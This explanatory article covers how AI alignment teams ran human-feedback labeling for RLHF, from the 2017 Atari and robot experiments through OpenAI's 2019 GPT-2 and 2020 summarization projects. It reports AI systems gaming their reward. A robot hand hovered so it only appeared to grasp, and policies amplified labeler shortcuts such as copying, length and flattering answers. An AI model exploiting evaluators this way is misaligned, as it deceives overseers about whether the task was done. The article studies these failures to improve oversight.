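# How AI alignment teams learned to manage human labelers

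## What human-feedback labeling is and why alignment teams took it on

Human-feedback labeling is paid work in which people judge an AI model's outputs so that developers can train the model on those judgments. For example, a labeler reads an online post and two machine-written summaries of it, then clicks on the better summary. A method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the model using many thousands of these choices. AI alignment teams, which study how to get AI systems to do what people want, did much of the early work on it. From 2019 on, teams at the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the nonprofit Redwood Research applied the method to language models, and people who had mostly studied machine learning ended up managing a workforce of labelers.

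Researchers applied the method to video games and simulated robots before they applied it to language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, and the language projects later adapted it.

### From one click to a trained model

In the 2017 project, the labeler saw two clips side by side, each one to two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. A screenshot in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows four buttons under the clips: "left is better", "right is better", "it's a tie" and "can't tell". Labelers took three to five seconds on average to answer. A tie counted half for each clip, and "can't tell" removed the pair from the data.

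With language models the labeler picks the better of two or more outputs for the same input, and one such choice is a comparison. The comparisons train a second neural network, the reward model, which takes an output and returns a single number, the reward. Only differences between rewards matter. For two outputs A and B, the reward model's predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is the sigmoid (an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability) of reward A minus reward B:

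P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If options A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that labelers prefer A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four options at a time to get more information from each reading of the input. The predicted probability that a labeler picks a given option is then e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four rewards.

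Training fits the rewards by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. If the model scores A one point above B and the labeler picked A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler picked B instead, the loss is 1.31 and the gap shrinks by a larger step. Over many labels on similar pairs, the gap settles where the predicted split matches the real one, which is at about 1 point if 73 labelers in 100 prefer A.

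Then comes the policy, the language model that developers actually want to improve. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score, adjusts the policy so that its outputs earn higher rewards. Left alone, this can push a language model into gibberish that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full score of a summary y for a post x as

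R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces the summary, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty lowers the reward for a summary that has become much more likely than it was before reinforcement learning. This preserves some variety and keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text in the reward model's training comparisons. The team can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

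### How a labeler's mistake reaches the policy

Labelers see very little of what the policy produces. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1% of the agent's behavior. In their language experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 labels, while training generated two million outputs. The reward model alone scores everything the labelers don't see. Reinforcement learning favors whatever that model scores highly, whether an output scores well because it is good or because it tends to fool labelers.

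Training against a reward model can greatly amplify labelers' preferences. Suppose 73% of labelers prefer a fluent summary with an invented detail to a clumsy accurate one, because few of them check it against the post. A reward model that fits these preferences correctly scores the fluent summary one point higher. Ziegler and colleagues give the optimal policy under the penalized score, which multiplies the original model's probability for each output by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so a preference of less than three to one among labelers becomes near certainty in the policy. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move toward it.

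OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators honestly reported what they saw. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for labelers' errors, but only random ones. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. The prediction then never exceeds 95%, however large the reward gap, so one careless click on an obvious pair does less damage. This adjustment doesn't help with the robot hand, where most people would make the same mistake. More labels would only reinforce a shared mistake like this, which is called a systematic error.

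Christiano and colleagues also compared human labels with perfect ones, which came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true game score. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of perfect labels or slightly worse. They often did only as well as 40% fewer perfect labels, so 5,500 human labels could be worth about 3,300 perfect ones. The researchers offered three possible causes: mistakes, inconsistency between labelers working on the same run, and the uneven pace of the work, which bunched the labels in a narrow range of game situations. They did not test which cause mattered most. They noted that a better pipeline for outsourcing the labels might solve the last two, which makes those two problems of management as much as of machine learning.

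Human labels worked better on some tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot, they clearly beat perfect labels, apparently because the instructions told labelers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, and the agent learned more from this than from the game's own score. Each human result came from a single training run, so the exact sizes of these differences deserve little weight. Still, the robot result suggests that one line of instructions could matter more than the labelers' error rate.

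### Why alignment researchers wanted the judgments

The simplest reason alignment teams took on human-feedback labeling was that many goals are hard to write down as a formula. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could satisfy a rough definition without doing what anyone wanted. OpenAI tried both methods with a backflip. Writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a clumsier flip than about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour to give. Where a program can check an answer, developers can now do without some of the human judgments, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that an incomplete checker may accept outputs that fail the intended task. It also notes that human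 judgments can favor flattering answers.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) extended the argument from backflips to human values. They argued that people's detailed preferences are too complex for simple rules, and that people often cannot state the rules behind their own intuitions but can judge particular cases. Researchers could therefore ask many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and optimize an AI system against that model. If people answered reliably, all the remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning, but they don't. They have biases, they lack specialist knowledge (judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowing both medicine and law), and some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too big to work through in the time available.

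Alignment researchers already had proposals for such questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observed that people can demonstrate some tasks, can only judge the results of others, and need help even to judge the results of the hardest. For the hardest tasks, they suggested that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge picks the winner. If one system recommends Bali for a vacation, its opponent can point out that the passport won't arrive in time, and the judge needs to weigh only that objection. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they left to be tested by experiment. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier subproblems. Both schemes would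 eventually need people to make judgments about language that are much harder than deciding which of two clips looks better.

Labeling summaries can be seen partly as practice for aligning more powerful systems. Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated in part by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. An invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but the mistakes of more powerful systems would likely be subtler and more dangerous. Ziegler and colleagues also recommended the method for both capability and safety reasons, and a model that people prefer is a better product.

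Irving and Askell suspected that the weak part might be the judge. Their intuition was that debate would correct biases and supply extra reasoning if the judge was above some level of ability, but would make the biases worse otherwise. They did not claim to know on which side of that level ordinary people fall. In an informal trial at OpenAI, a layperson watching two experts argue about computer science sided with the one who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert had no way to find this out and correct it. In a second debate, on another question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell acknowledged that two debates prove nothing about debate in general, but the failure is still instructive because it came from how the task was arranged, not from any lack of intelligence in the judge. The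 ability of judges remains an open research question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

Irving and Askell proposed studying the judges and improving them. They wanted to know whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether training helps, and whether skill on one subject carries over to another. They had in mind the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and showed that brief training had lasting effects. Unlike most social science studies, an alignment project can train its judges and drop those who still give poor data, provided that dropping them does not introduce too much bias. Irving and Askell thought the work might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions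 of short interactions. When OpenAI announced the paper, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was hiring full-time social scientists.

### The parts of the job

80,000 Hours' *Data collection for AI alignment*, a page by an organization that gives career advice, breaks the work down as follows:

- working out who will be good at the task, then finding and hiring them
- designing training materials, pay levels and incentives
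- turning what researchers need into clear instructions, and predicting how labelers will misread them
- building interfaces in which labelers can work easily and researchers can change the task
- scheduling, above all when one labeler's output is the next labeler's input
- checking quality, by catching bad data fast or by arranging labelers in more and less trusted tiers

Most of this already existed on a small scale in 2017. Labelers signed up for slots in a spreadsheet. Those working on Atari games first had to play the game themselves for five minutes. Labelers could use arrow keys to work faster, and they messaged a member of the team if they ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes. The instructions covered awkward cases. If the player was already dead when a clip began, for example, labelers were to treat the clip as average play. Scheduling mattered even at this scale, and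 Christiano and colleagues traced one simulated robot's irregular progress to a single labeler who had departed from the usual schedule. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### Measuring whether the labels are any good

The 2017 team could use the score in an Atari game to check how good its labels were. Summaries have no such score, so teams working with language relied on the agreement rate, which is how often two people make the same choice on the same comparison. The rate is only meaningful when compared with chance, since two people who guess will agree 50% of the time with two options and 25% of the time with four. Researchers in the 2019 project agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four options, and those in the 2020 project agreed 73% of the time on two. Although the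 second rate is higher, both are a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Even careful labelers will sometimes disagree. If labelers as a group split 73 to 27 over a pair, two of them chosen at random will agree only 61% of the time. This is why researchers compare their labelers' agreement rates with how often the researchers agree with each other. Teams watched researcher–labeler agreement most closely, meaning how often the research team and the labelers it had hired agreed. Stiennon and colleagues treated this rate as a measure of quality because they defined a good summary as one that was good by their own judgment, and hired labelers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves.

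Agreement among the labelers alone is weaker evidence, because labelers who take the same shortcut also agree. Ziegler and colleagues found this in 2019, when their labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source.

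## The 2019 GPT-2 experiments, in which labelers rewarded copying

The experiments used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the web. Ziegler and colleagues further trained a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on human labels for four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, and labelers picked the happiest of four continuations for one task and the most vividly descriptive for the other. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

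Training GPT-2 to continue passages in a happy or descriptive style was easy. With 5,000 labels per task, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text, and using 20,000 labels gave no clear improvement. They also preferred the happy continuations 77% of the time to those of a model that the researchers had trained on an automatic sentiment score derived from Amazon reviews. Training GPT-2 to summarize was harder, and the main models used 60,000 labels. Labelers rated the summaries highly, but the researchers did not.

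### How Scale AI ran the labeling

OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI's software sent Scale an input with four outputs, and Scale sent back the one a labeler had chosen. The researchers explained each task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. For Reddit posts, they defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary included information that did not appear in the text. The instructions did not discourage copying, and those for news also told labelers to mark down quotations that were not word for word.

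The unusual part of the order was its speed. A reward model that has only seen the original GPT-2's outputs may misjudge the rather different ones that the policy produces later, so the researchers wanted fresh labels throughout training. This is called online collection. They set the number of labels due by the time the policy had produced n of its 2 million training outputs as

labels due = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

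Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts and N is the final total. Labelers had to provide three quarters of the remaining labels by the halfway point of training. Training paused whenever labeling fell behind, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each returned in under 30 minutes. Scale normally sent each task through several people, then held the finished batch while it learned more about how reliable those people were. It had no time for either here, so one labeler answered each question and Scale sent the answer straight back to OpenAI. The exception was 5% of the questions, which five people answered so that the researchers could measure agreement.

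Since Scale couldn't check every answer, it checked the labelers, using benchmark questions with answers already agreed on:

1. Scale taught the task to a small group of labelers it already trusted.
2. Several of them answered the same questions, with options written by the original GPT-2. If nearly all of them chose the same option, the question became a benchmark question.
3. Scale mixed these questions into the work of a much larger group of freelancers, who did most of the labeling and were not supposed to know which questions were tests.
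4. Software estimated each freelancer's reliability from the results. It gave out more benchmark questions when someone's quality seemed to dip, and Scale removed people who did too badly.

This checking added to the cost. The 60,000 labels exclude answers to test questions and the discarded work of people who failed them, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that in a short training run these extra labels could easily outnumber the ones used.

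Questions on which trusted labelers agree are easier than average, so a good score on them does not show that someone judges close cases well. Scale AI accepted this because it mainly wanted to remove people who were guessing or unqualified, while allowing honest differences of taste. The descriptiveness task had a more serious problem, because the most descriptive continuation was usually the longest. Labelers could pick the longest option every time, pass the test questions and earn far more than by reading carefully. Scale noticed when quality dipped in an audit and the average time per question fell. It then added test questions in which the longest option was wrong.

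Scale also had labelers redo a small sample of the researchers' own comparisons every day, with an alert if the results got worse. These checks could catch a shortcut if it conflicted with the agreed answers or the researchers' sample, or if it noticeably changed how fast labelers worked. They missed the labelers' preference for copying on the summarization tasks.

### Labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries

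The researchers evaluated the summaries on 1,024 posts or articles from each dataset. For each one, three labelers compared a pair of summaries, and the majority vote decided the winner. The model trained on 60,000 labels beat human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But it lost to a baseline that used the first three sentences of the text as the summary, winning 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news.

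The model copied most of its sentences from the source. The table below gives the share of sentences in each model's summaries that appear word for word in the source, and how many summaries out of 30 contained only statements the source supported. The researchers judged accuracy themselves.

| Source of the summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
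|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries, then on 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

Copying had an advantage, because a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often changed the meaning by swapping names or joining parts of different sentences. Thirty summaries per dataset are too few to settle small differences, but the gap on Reddit was large, at 26 against 11.

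The trained model was selective about what it copied. It opened with the first three words of the source in 28% of Reddit summaries and 78% of news summaries. It did so in only 0.2% of cases when a Reddit post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay", and in 1.4% when a news article began with a short label and a colon. The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, and the reward model may have learned little beyond a preference for copied text.

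The labelers' verdict conflicted with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. GPT-2 scored higher on ROUGE on both datasets when trained on human-written summaries than when trained on labels, but labelers preferred the label-trained version 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. ROUGE is crude, and it favors a model trained on the same kind of summary. The labelers were not neutral either, because the researchers used the same pool of people to train and evaluate the model. A high score therefore showed that the model suited those labelers, whatever their reasons. Ziegler and colleagues called this perilous and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

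### Why copying won

Copying may have been the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 wrote something unsupported in 24 of the 30 summaries that the researchers checked on each dataset. The few summaries it copied were accurate, so a careful labeler choosing among its outputs would often have picked a copied one. Reinforcement learning then made copying more common. If so, the labelers did what the researchers asked, and the fault lay in the instructions, which penalized inaccuracy but not copying.

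This does not explain why the same labelers rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers had found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers therefore suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, since spotting a familiar sentence is much faster than checking a paraphrase. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) states that labelers wanted to work as fast as possible and could do so by selecting whatever copied, but in the paper the researchers wrote only that some labelers may have done this. They published no response times or interviews for the summarization tasks, so the shortcut is an inference from the labelers' choices, though a reasonable one given what freelancers had done with the longest option.

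Benchmark questions probably did little to catch labelers who looked only for copying. Their options came from the original GPT-2, so if one of the four was copied, it was likely to be the accurate one, and trusted labelers would tend to agree on it. A freelancer who looked only for copying could therefore pass. Later in training, most options were copies, and the questions used for training no longer resembled the benchmark questions. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler could by then tell the two kinds apart.

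A year later, a team including six of the eight original researchers found a more charitable explanation for the news result. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers much more closely, and these labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were about 50% longer, which explained part of the gap, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length. The researchers then reviewed a sample of 143 comparisons and looked closely at 20 in which labelers had favored the three sentences by at least 3 points. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. These summaries were probably highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers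 concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

So the 84% result on news may be due as much to the human-written summaries as to the labelers. The labelers' choices on Reddit are harder to excuse. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, whereas in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly on Reddit. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because the later team had removed posts with very short summaries, which were often bad.

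The 2019 project showed that a labeling operation with written instructions, worked examples and constant testing can still reward something the researchers didn't want. But no second group of labelers did the same work under different conditions, so we can't tell how much of the copying came from the wording of the instructions, the pressure to work fast or the weak tests. Adding one line against copying to the instructions might have fixed most of the problem, but the researchers did not report a run with such a line.

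When the researchers trained GPT-2 on human-written summaries before training it on 60,000 labels, it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. The labeling operation was the same, so the starting model had a large effect on how much the labelers' preference for copying shaped the result. Labelers still preferred the model that copied heavily to this one, 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news.

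Chance also makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. Training runs with human labels were expensive, and the researchers could not repeat many of them. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they attributed to noise. Their claim that data quality was the main limit on their results was an informed opinion.

### How often researchers and labelers agreed

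To check the labels, the researchers took 100 questions from each of two tasks, sentiment and Reddit summaries, that five labelers had already answered. Two researchers then answered each question. The table gives figures from the paper's appendix for the chance that two people picked the same option out of four.

| Who is being compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
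| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

In the body of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues instead report researcher–labeler agreement as 38% on sentiment and 46% on Reddit. The appendix gives those figures for agreement between two labelers. The appendix is more likely to be right because it lists every pairing with its margin of error, but the paper does not resolve the conflict.

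Either way, the labels were much better than guesses but much worse than the researchers' own. The discrepancy between the appendix and the body of the paper still matters for explaining the copying. If the appendix is right, labelers judging Reddit summaries agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut or a different idea of a good summary. On sentiment, they agreed with the researchers more often than with each other, which fits labelers who wanted the same thing as the researchers but made scattered mistakes. If the body of the paper is right, the Reddit figures are no longer evidence of a shared shortcut. Under either version, the margins of error are wide enough that the eight-point gap on Reddit could be chance.

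All of these questions used outputs from the original GPT-2, before copying became common. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well labelers and researchers agreed late in training, when labelers often had to choose among several copied summaries. The 38% figure for Reddit is only about a sixth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

### What the researchers decided to change

The team had already given up on numerical ratings. In an earlier version, labelers scored each output from 1 to 10, which in principle gives researchers more information than a single choice. But good labelers often used the scale differently, so one person's 6 was another's 8, and the researchers had to rescale the scores before comparing them. If most scores were 7s and 8s, a labeler could pass the quality filter with a simple strategy and little reading. Scores also drifted as the policy changed,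 because labelers adjusted to the outputs they had seen recently. Asking labelers to pick the best of four options avoided most of these problems, and in tests with artificial tasks Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as numbers.

The team's main recommendation was to stop collecting labels during training. Online collection tied the labeling, the reward model and the policy into one system, so a bug in any part could break the whole run and was hard to isolate. It also let bad labels through, because by the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers had often been used to train the reward model. The team frequently discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

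The 2019 paper proposed batched collection instead. The team would collect a large set of labels on the current policy's outputs, check them, train the reward model, then train the policy against that fixed reward model before collecting the next set. The reward model would still be trained on outputs from improved policies, but Scale would have much longer to catch bad work. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batched collection in 2020 and kept in much closer contact with labelers.

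The researchers had used online collection because they thought the summaries needed it. They compared it with offline collection, in which labelers see only the original GPT-2's outputs. Labelers preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time on Reddit and 65% on news, though the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%. The result suggests that labels on newer outputs help, and batched collection also provides such labels. It doesn't show whether fast labeling works better than careful labeling, because the researchers had ordered the offline labels with the same quick turnaround, so both models learned from hurried work.

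Ziegler and colleagues also wanted less ambiguous questions. Suppose one summary gets a name wrong and another leaves out how the story ends. Two honest people can agree on both faults and still disagree about which summary is better. This makes labels less consistent and careless labelers harder to catch, since a manager cannot easily tell a guess from a defensible opinion. They suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people might name different problems as the worst, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real one. They did not test the idea, which would presumably take labelers longer than clicking on one of four options.

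The last change they suggested came from an accident in which the labelers' preferences had been perfectly clear. While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward on the sentiment task. Reversing the whole score would normally have rewarded GPT-2 for drifting away from ordinary English and produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting, which canceled the reversal for that part. In effect, the policy was training to maximize

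−r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

This is the usual penalized score with only the reward reversed. GPT-2 kept writing fluent English but learned to produce whatever labelers liked least. The researchers had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing an innocent passage. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, a video script later published by Writer, attributes the problem to one researcher's typo and a single minus sign, and omits the second reversal that kept the text readable.

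Ziegler and colleagues thought that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers signal a problem and halt production, could have prevented this. Any labeler who saw four obscene continuations in a row could have stopped the run. This would work less well when labels are collected in batches, because labelers see a policy's outputs only after that round of training is over, so someone on the research team has to watch the run.

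## The labeling operation behind the 2020 summarization models

Scale AI managed the labelers in 2019, but Stiennon and colleagues did most of the managing themselves a year later. They recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, then trained and supervised them. OpenAI said there were about 80 labelers, and the researchers thanked 36 of them by name in the paper.

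The training task was narrower than before. Labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts, about two thirds of which concerned relationships. Each summary had to be shorter than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). A good summary conveyed the post faithfully to someone who would never read it, and labelers were supposed to judge this as the researchers would have.

### From the researchers' own comparisons to a trained workforce

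The researchers began by comparing many pairs of summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They drafted instructions for a larger group only after that. Someone who has never had to choose between a vague summary and a slightly wrong one may not realize that the instructions should cover that choice.

Recruits went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, but did not publish either threshold or the number of recruits who fell short.

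The team paid labelers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. This removed the temptation to pick the longest option without reading, as freelancers had done in 2019. It also removed the reason to hurry, which may be why the team tested for speed.

The instructions for Reddit opened with an explanation of the site and a table translating its slang. They then listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style as the qualities of a good summary, with more weight on the earlier ones. The researchers told labelers that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that they would learn the balance through practice and feedback. The part that the team published does not mention copying.

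A comparison in the paper's appendix shows how hard it can be to balance accuracy against coverage. The writer of a post is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. According to one summary, she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. This is inaccurate because she never quite says she has doubts about trying on dresses. According to the other, she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second, and both choices are defensible even under the instructions. The researchers picked this case out of ten as an illustration, so it isn't typical.

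For some evaluations, labelers instead scored single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers gave more exact instructions for this task, describing what deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7 on each scale. A summary with any claim that was not in the post, "no matter how small", could score at most 5 for accuracy. The researchers also had a few labelers try the task first, then wrote a page answering their questions for everyone else.

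### Notes written before reading the post

Before each comparison, labelers read the summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. The team called these notes "naive interpretations". Someone who has already read the post fills in the gaps in a summary without noticing them. The researchers found that the notes revealed ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed.

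One record in the data that Stiennon and colleagues released concerns a car accident in the Netherlands. The writer of the post had been hit from the side and slid two or three meters, and wanted the other driver's speed investigated. A partly trained policy summarized this as an accident that caused "2-3m damage to my car", and added "driving way faster than usual" without saying who was driving. The labeler's note on this summary was "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The note on the human-written summary was "Unclear what happened." After reading the post, the labeler chose the human-written summary. Labelers could edit their notes afterwards, so the notes may not match their first impressions.

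The notes may also have made it harder for labelers to use copying as a shortcut, because they had to work out what a summary meant before they could look for sentences copied from the source. The team did not claim this benefit or compare labels made with and without the notes.

Labelers then marked their choice on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. In the accident example, the labeler entered 8. The scale showed how sure the labeler was of each choice, but people use such scales differently. The researchers therefore occasionally did comparisons themselves and calculated a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which that person's choices should match the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. They used only labels above these thresholds to choose the best reward model.

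### Keeping labelers in line with the researchers

Usually only one labeler answered each comparison, but 10–20% of each person's questions came from a pool that labelers shared. The researchers used agreement rates on these questions as a crude measure of quality. They also showed labelers the cases on which they had disagreed with others so that they could improve, whereas Scale's benchmark questions in 2019 had mainly been used to find people to remove.

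Much of this correction happened in conversation. Labelers used a shared chat room to ask the researchers questions and discuss difficult comparisons with each other. The researchers held office hours and sometimes made one-on-one video calls to go over disagreements. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired those who performed worst.

Labelers who talk this much could gradually change their standards together, and their agreement rate would not reveal it. To guard against this, the researchers included comparisons in most batches between a human-written summary and one from a model trained only to imitate such summaries. If labelers began to favor one kind more often than before, their standards had probably changed. Their preference stayed roughly constant throughout the project.

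### How closely labelers matched the researchers

The researchers measured agreement on several sets of comparisons, each with two options. The margins are one standard error.

| Comparisons | Researcher and labeler | Two labelers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning | 77% ± 2 | not given | 73% ± 4 |
| Training data | 73% ± 3 (estimate) | 72% | not given |
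| Main evaluations on Reddit posts | 73% ± 3 | 73% ± 2 | not given |
| Hardest pairs | about 65%, weakest labelers | not given | about 65% |
| Easiest pairs | about 85%, best labelers | not given | about 80% |
| Pairs the researchers had discussed | not given | not given | about 95% |

The two figures in the first row differ by four points, which is within the margin of error, so they do not establish that labelers understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other. That result is possible, though, because a consistent labeler can agree with each of two inconsistent researchers more often than the researchers agree with each other. The researchers chose this set because they had labeled more of it than of any other. The 73% estimate for the training data better describes the project as a whole because it includes all labelers, weighted by how much work they did.

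On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect agreement, researcher–labeler agreement on Reddit summaries rose from 17% in 2019 to 46% in 2020, while researchers agreed with each other about as well as before. The 2019 figure is 28% if the number in the body of that year's paper is the correct one. The conversion is rough because the summaries were different and the 2020 team left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Even so, labelers had closed most of the gap between how often they agreed with researchers and how often researchers agreed with each other.

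The 95% figure could mean that most disagreements come from something one person overlooked, which a colleague can point out. It could also mean that people change their answers to agree with each other when they talk. The researchers did not explain how they chose the pairs they discussed, and they did not have a second group discuss and judge the same pairs. They thought much of the disagreement came from how difficult and subjective the comparisons were.

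Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons, because collecting three for each would have covered only a third as many. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's next large labeling project, compares agreement among that project's labelers with the 73% rate at which the summarization researchers agreed with each other.

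All of these rates measure how closely labelers' judgments matched the researchers'. If a labeler caught an error that the researchers had missed, the disagreement would count against the labeler. This matters little when the researchers can read the post and see which summary is better. The team warned that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and that people affected by the technology should help define good behavior for those tasks.

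### Why discarding doubtful labels did not help

The reward model generally became less accurate when the team threw out the worst labels. It learned less from labels that people had given with low confidence than from confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Leaving out the labelers who agreed less with others did not help either. The researchers gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

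One likely reason is that a doubtful label still contains some information. If a labeler is right 60% of the time on close pairs, each choice is more likely than not to move the reward model in the right direction, and scattered mistakes partly cancel out. Discarding labels also shrinks the dataset. The researchers found that each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so halving the data would lower accuracy by about as much unless the remaining labels were good enough to make up for it.

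Filtering by confidence also leaves mostly pairs with an obvious winner, because people are least sure about close pairs. But a reward model has to rank close pairs as the policy improves. The hardest comparisons in the project were between two summaries from the same trained policy, and a reward model trained on few close pairs may score such summaries badly.

Screening may still have been worthwhile despite this result, because the team only tried leaving out labels from people who had already passed the training stage. Even the weakest of these labelers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs. People who guessed or always chose the longer summary could do far more damage. Firing weak labelers could also still make sense, since an hour of their time costs as much as an hour of a good labeler's, and the filtering experiments only tested discarding labels that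 the team had already paid for.

The team judged reward models mainly by how often they predicted labelers' choices. If most labelers shared a mistaken preference, a reward model would score well by learning it, and filtering that removed some of the mistake could seem useless or harmful.

### A preference for length that reached the policy

The 2020 labelers shared a preference for longer summaries. According to OpenAI, the policies adapted to this preference and converged on the longest length allowed. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. The preference was not clearly a mistake, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and labelers rated the policy's coverage particularly highly.

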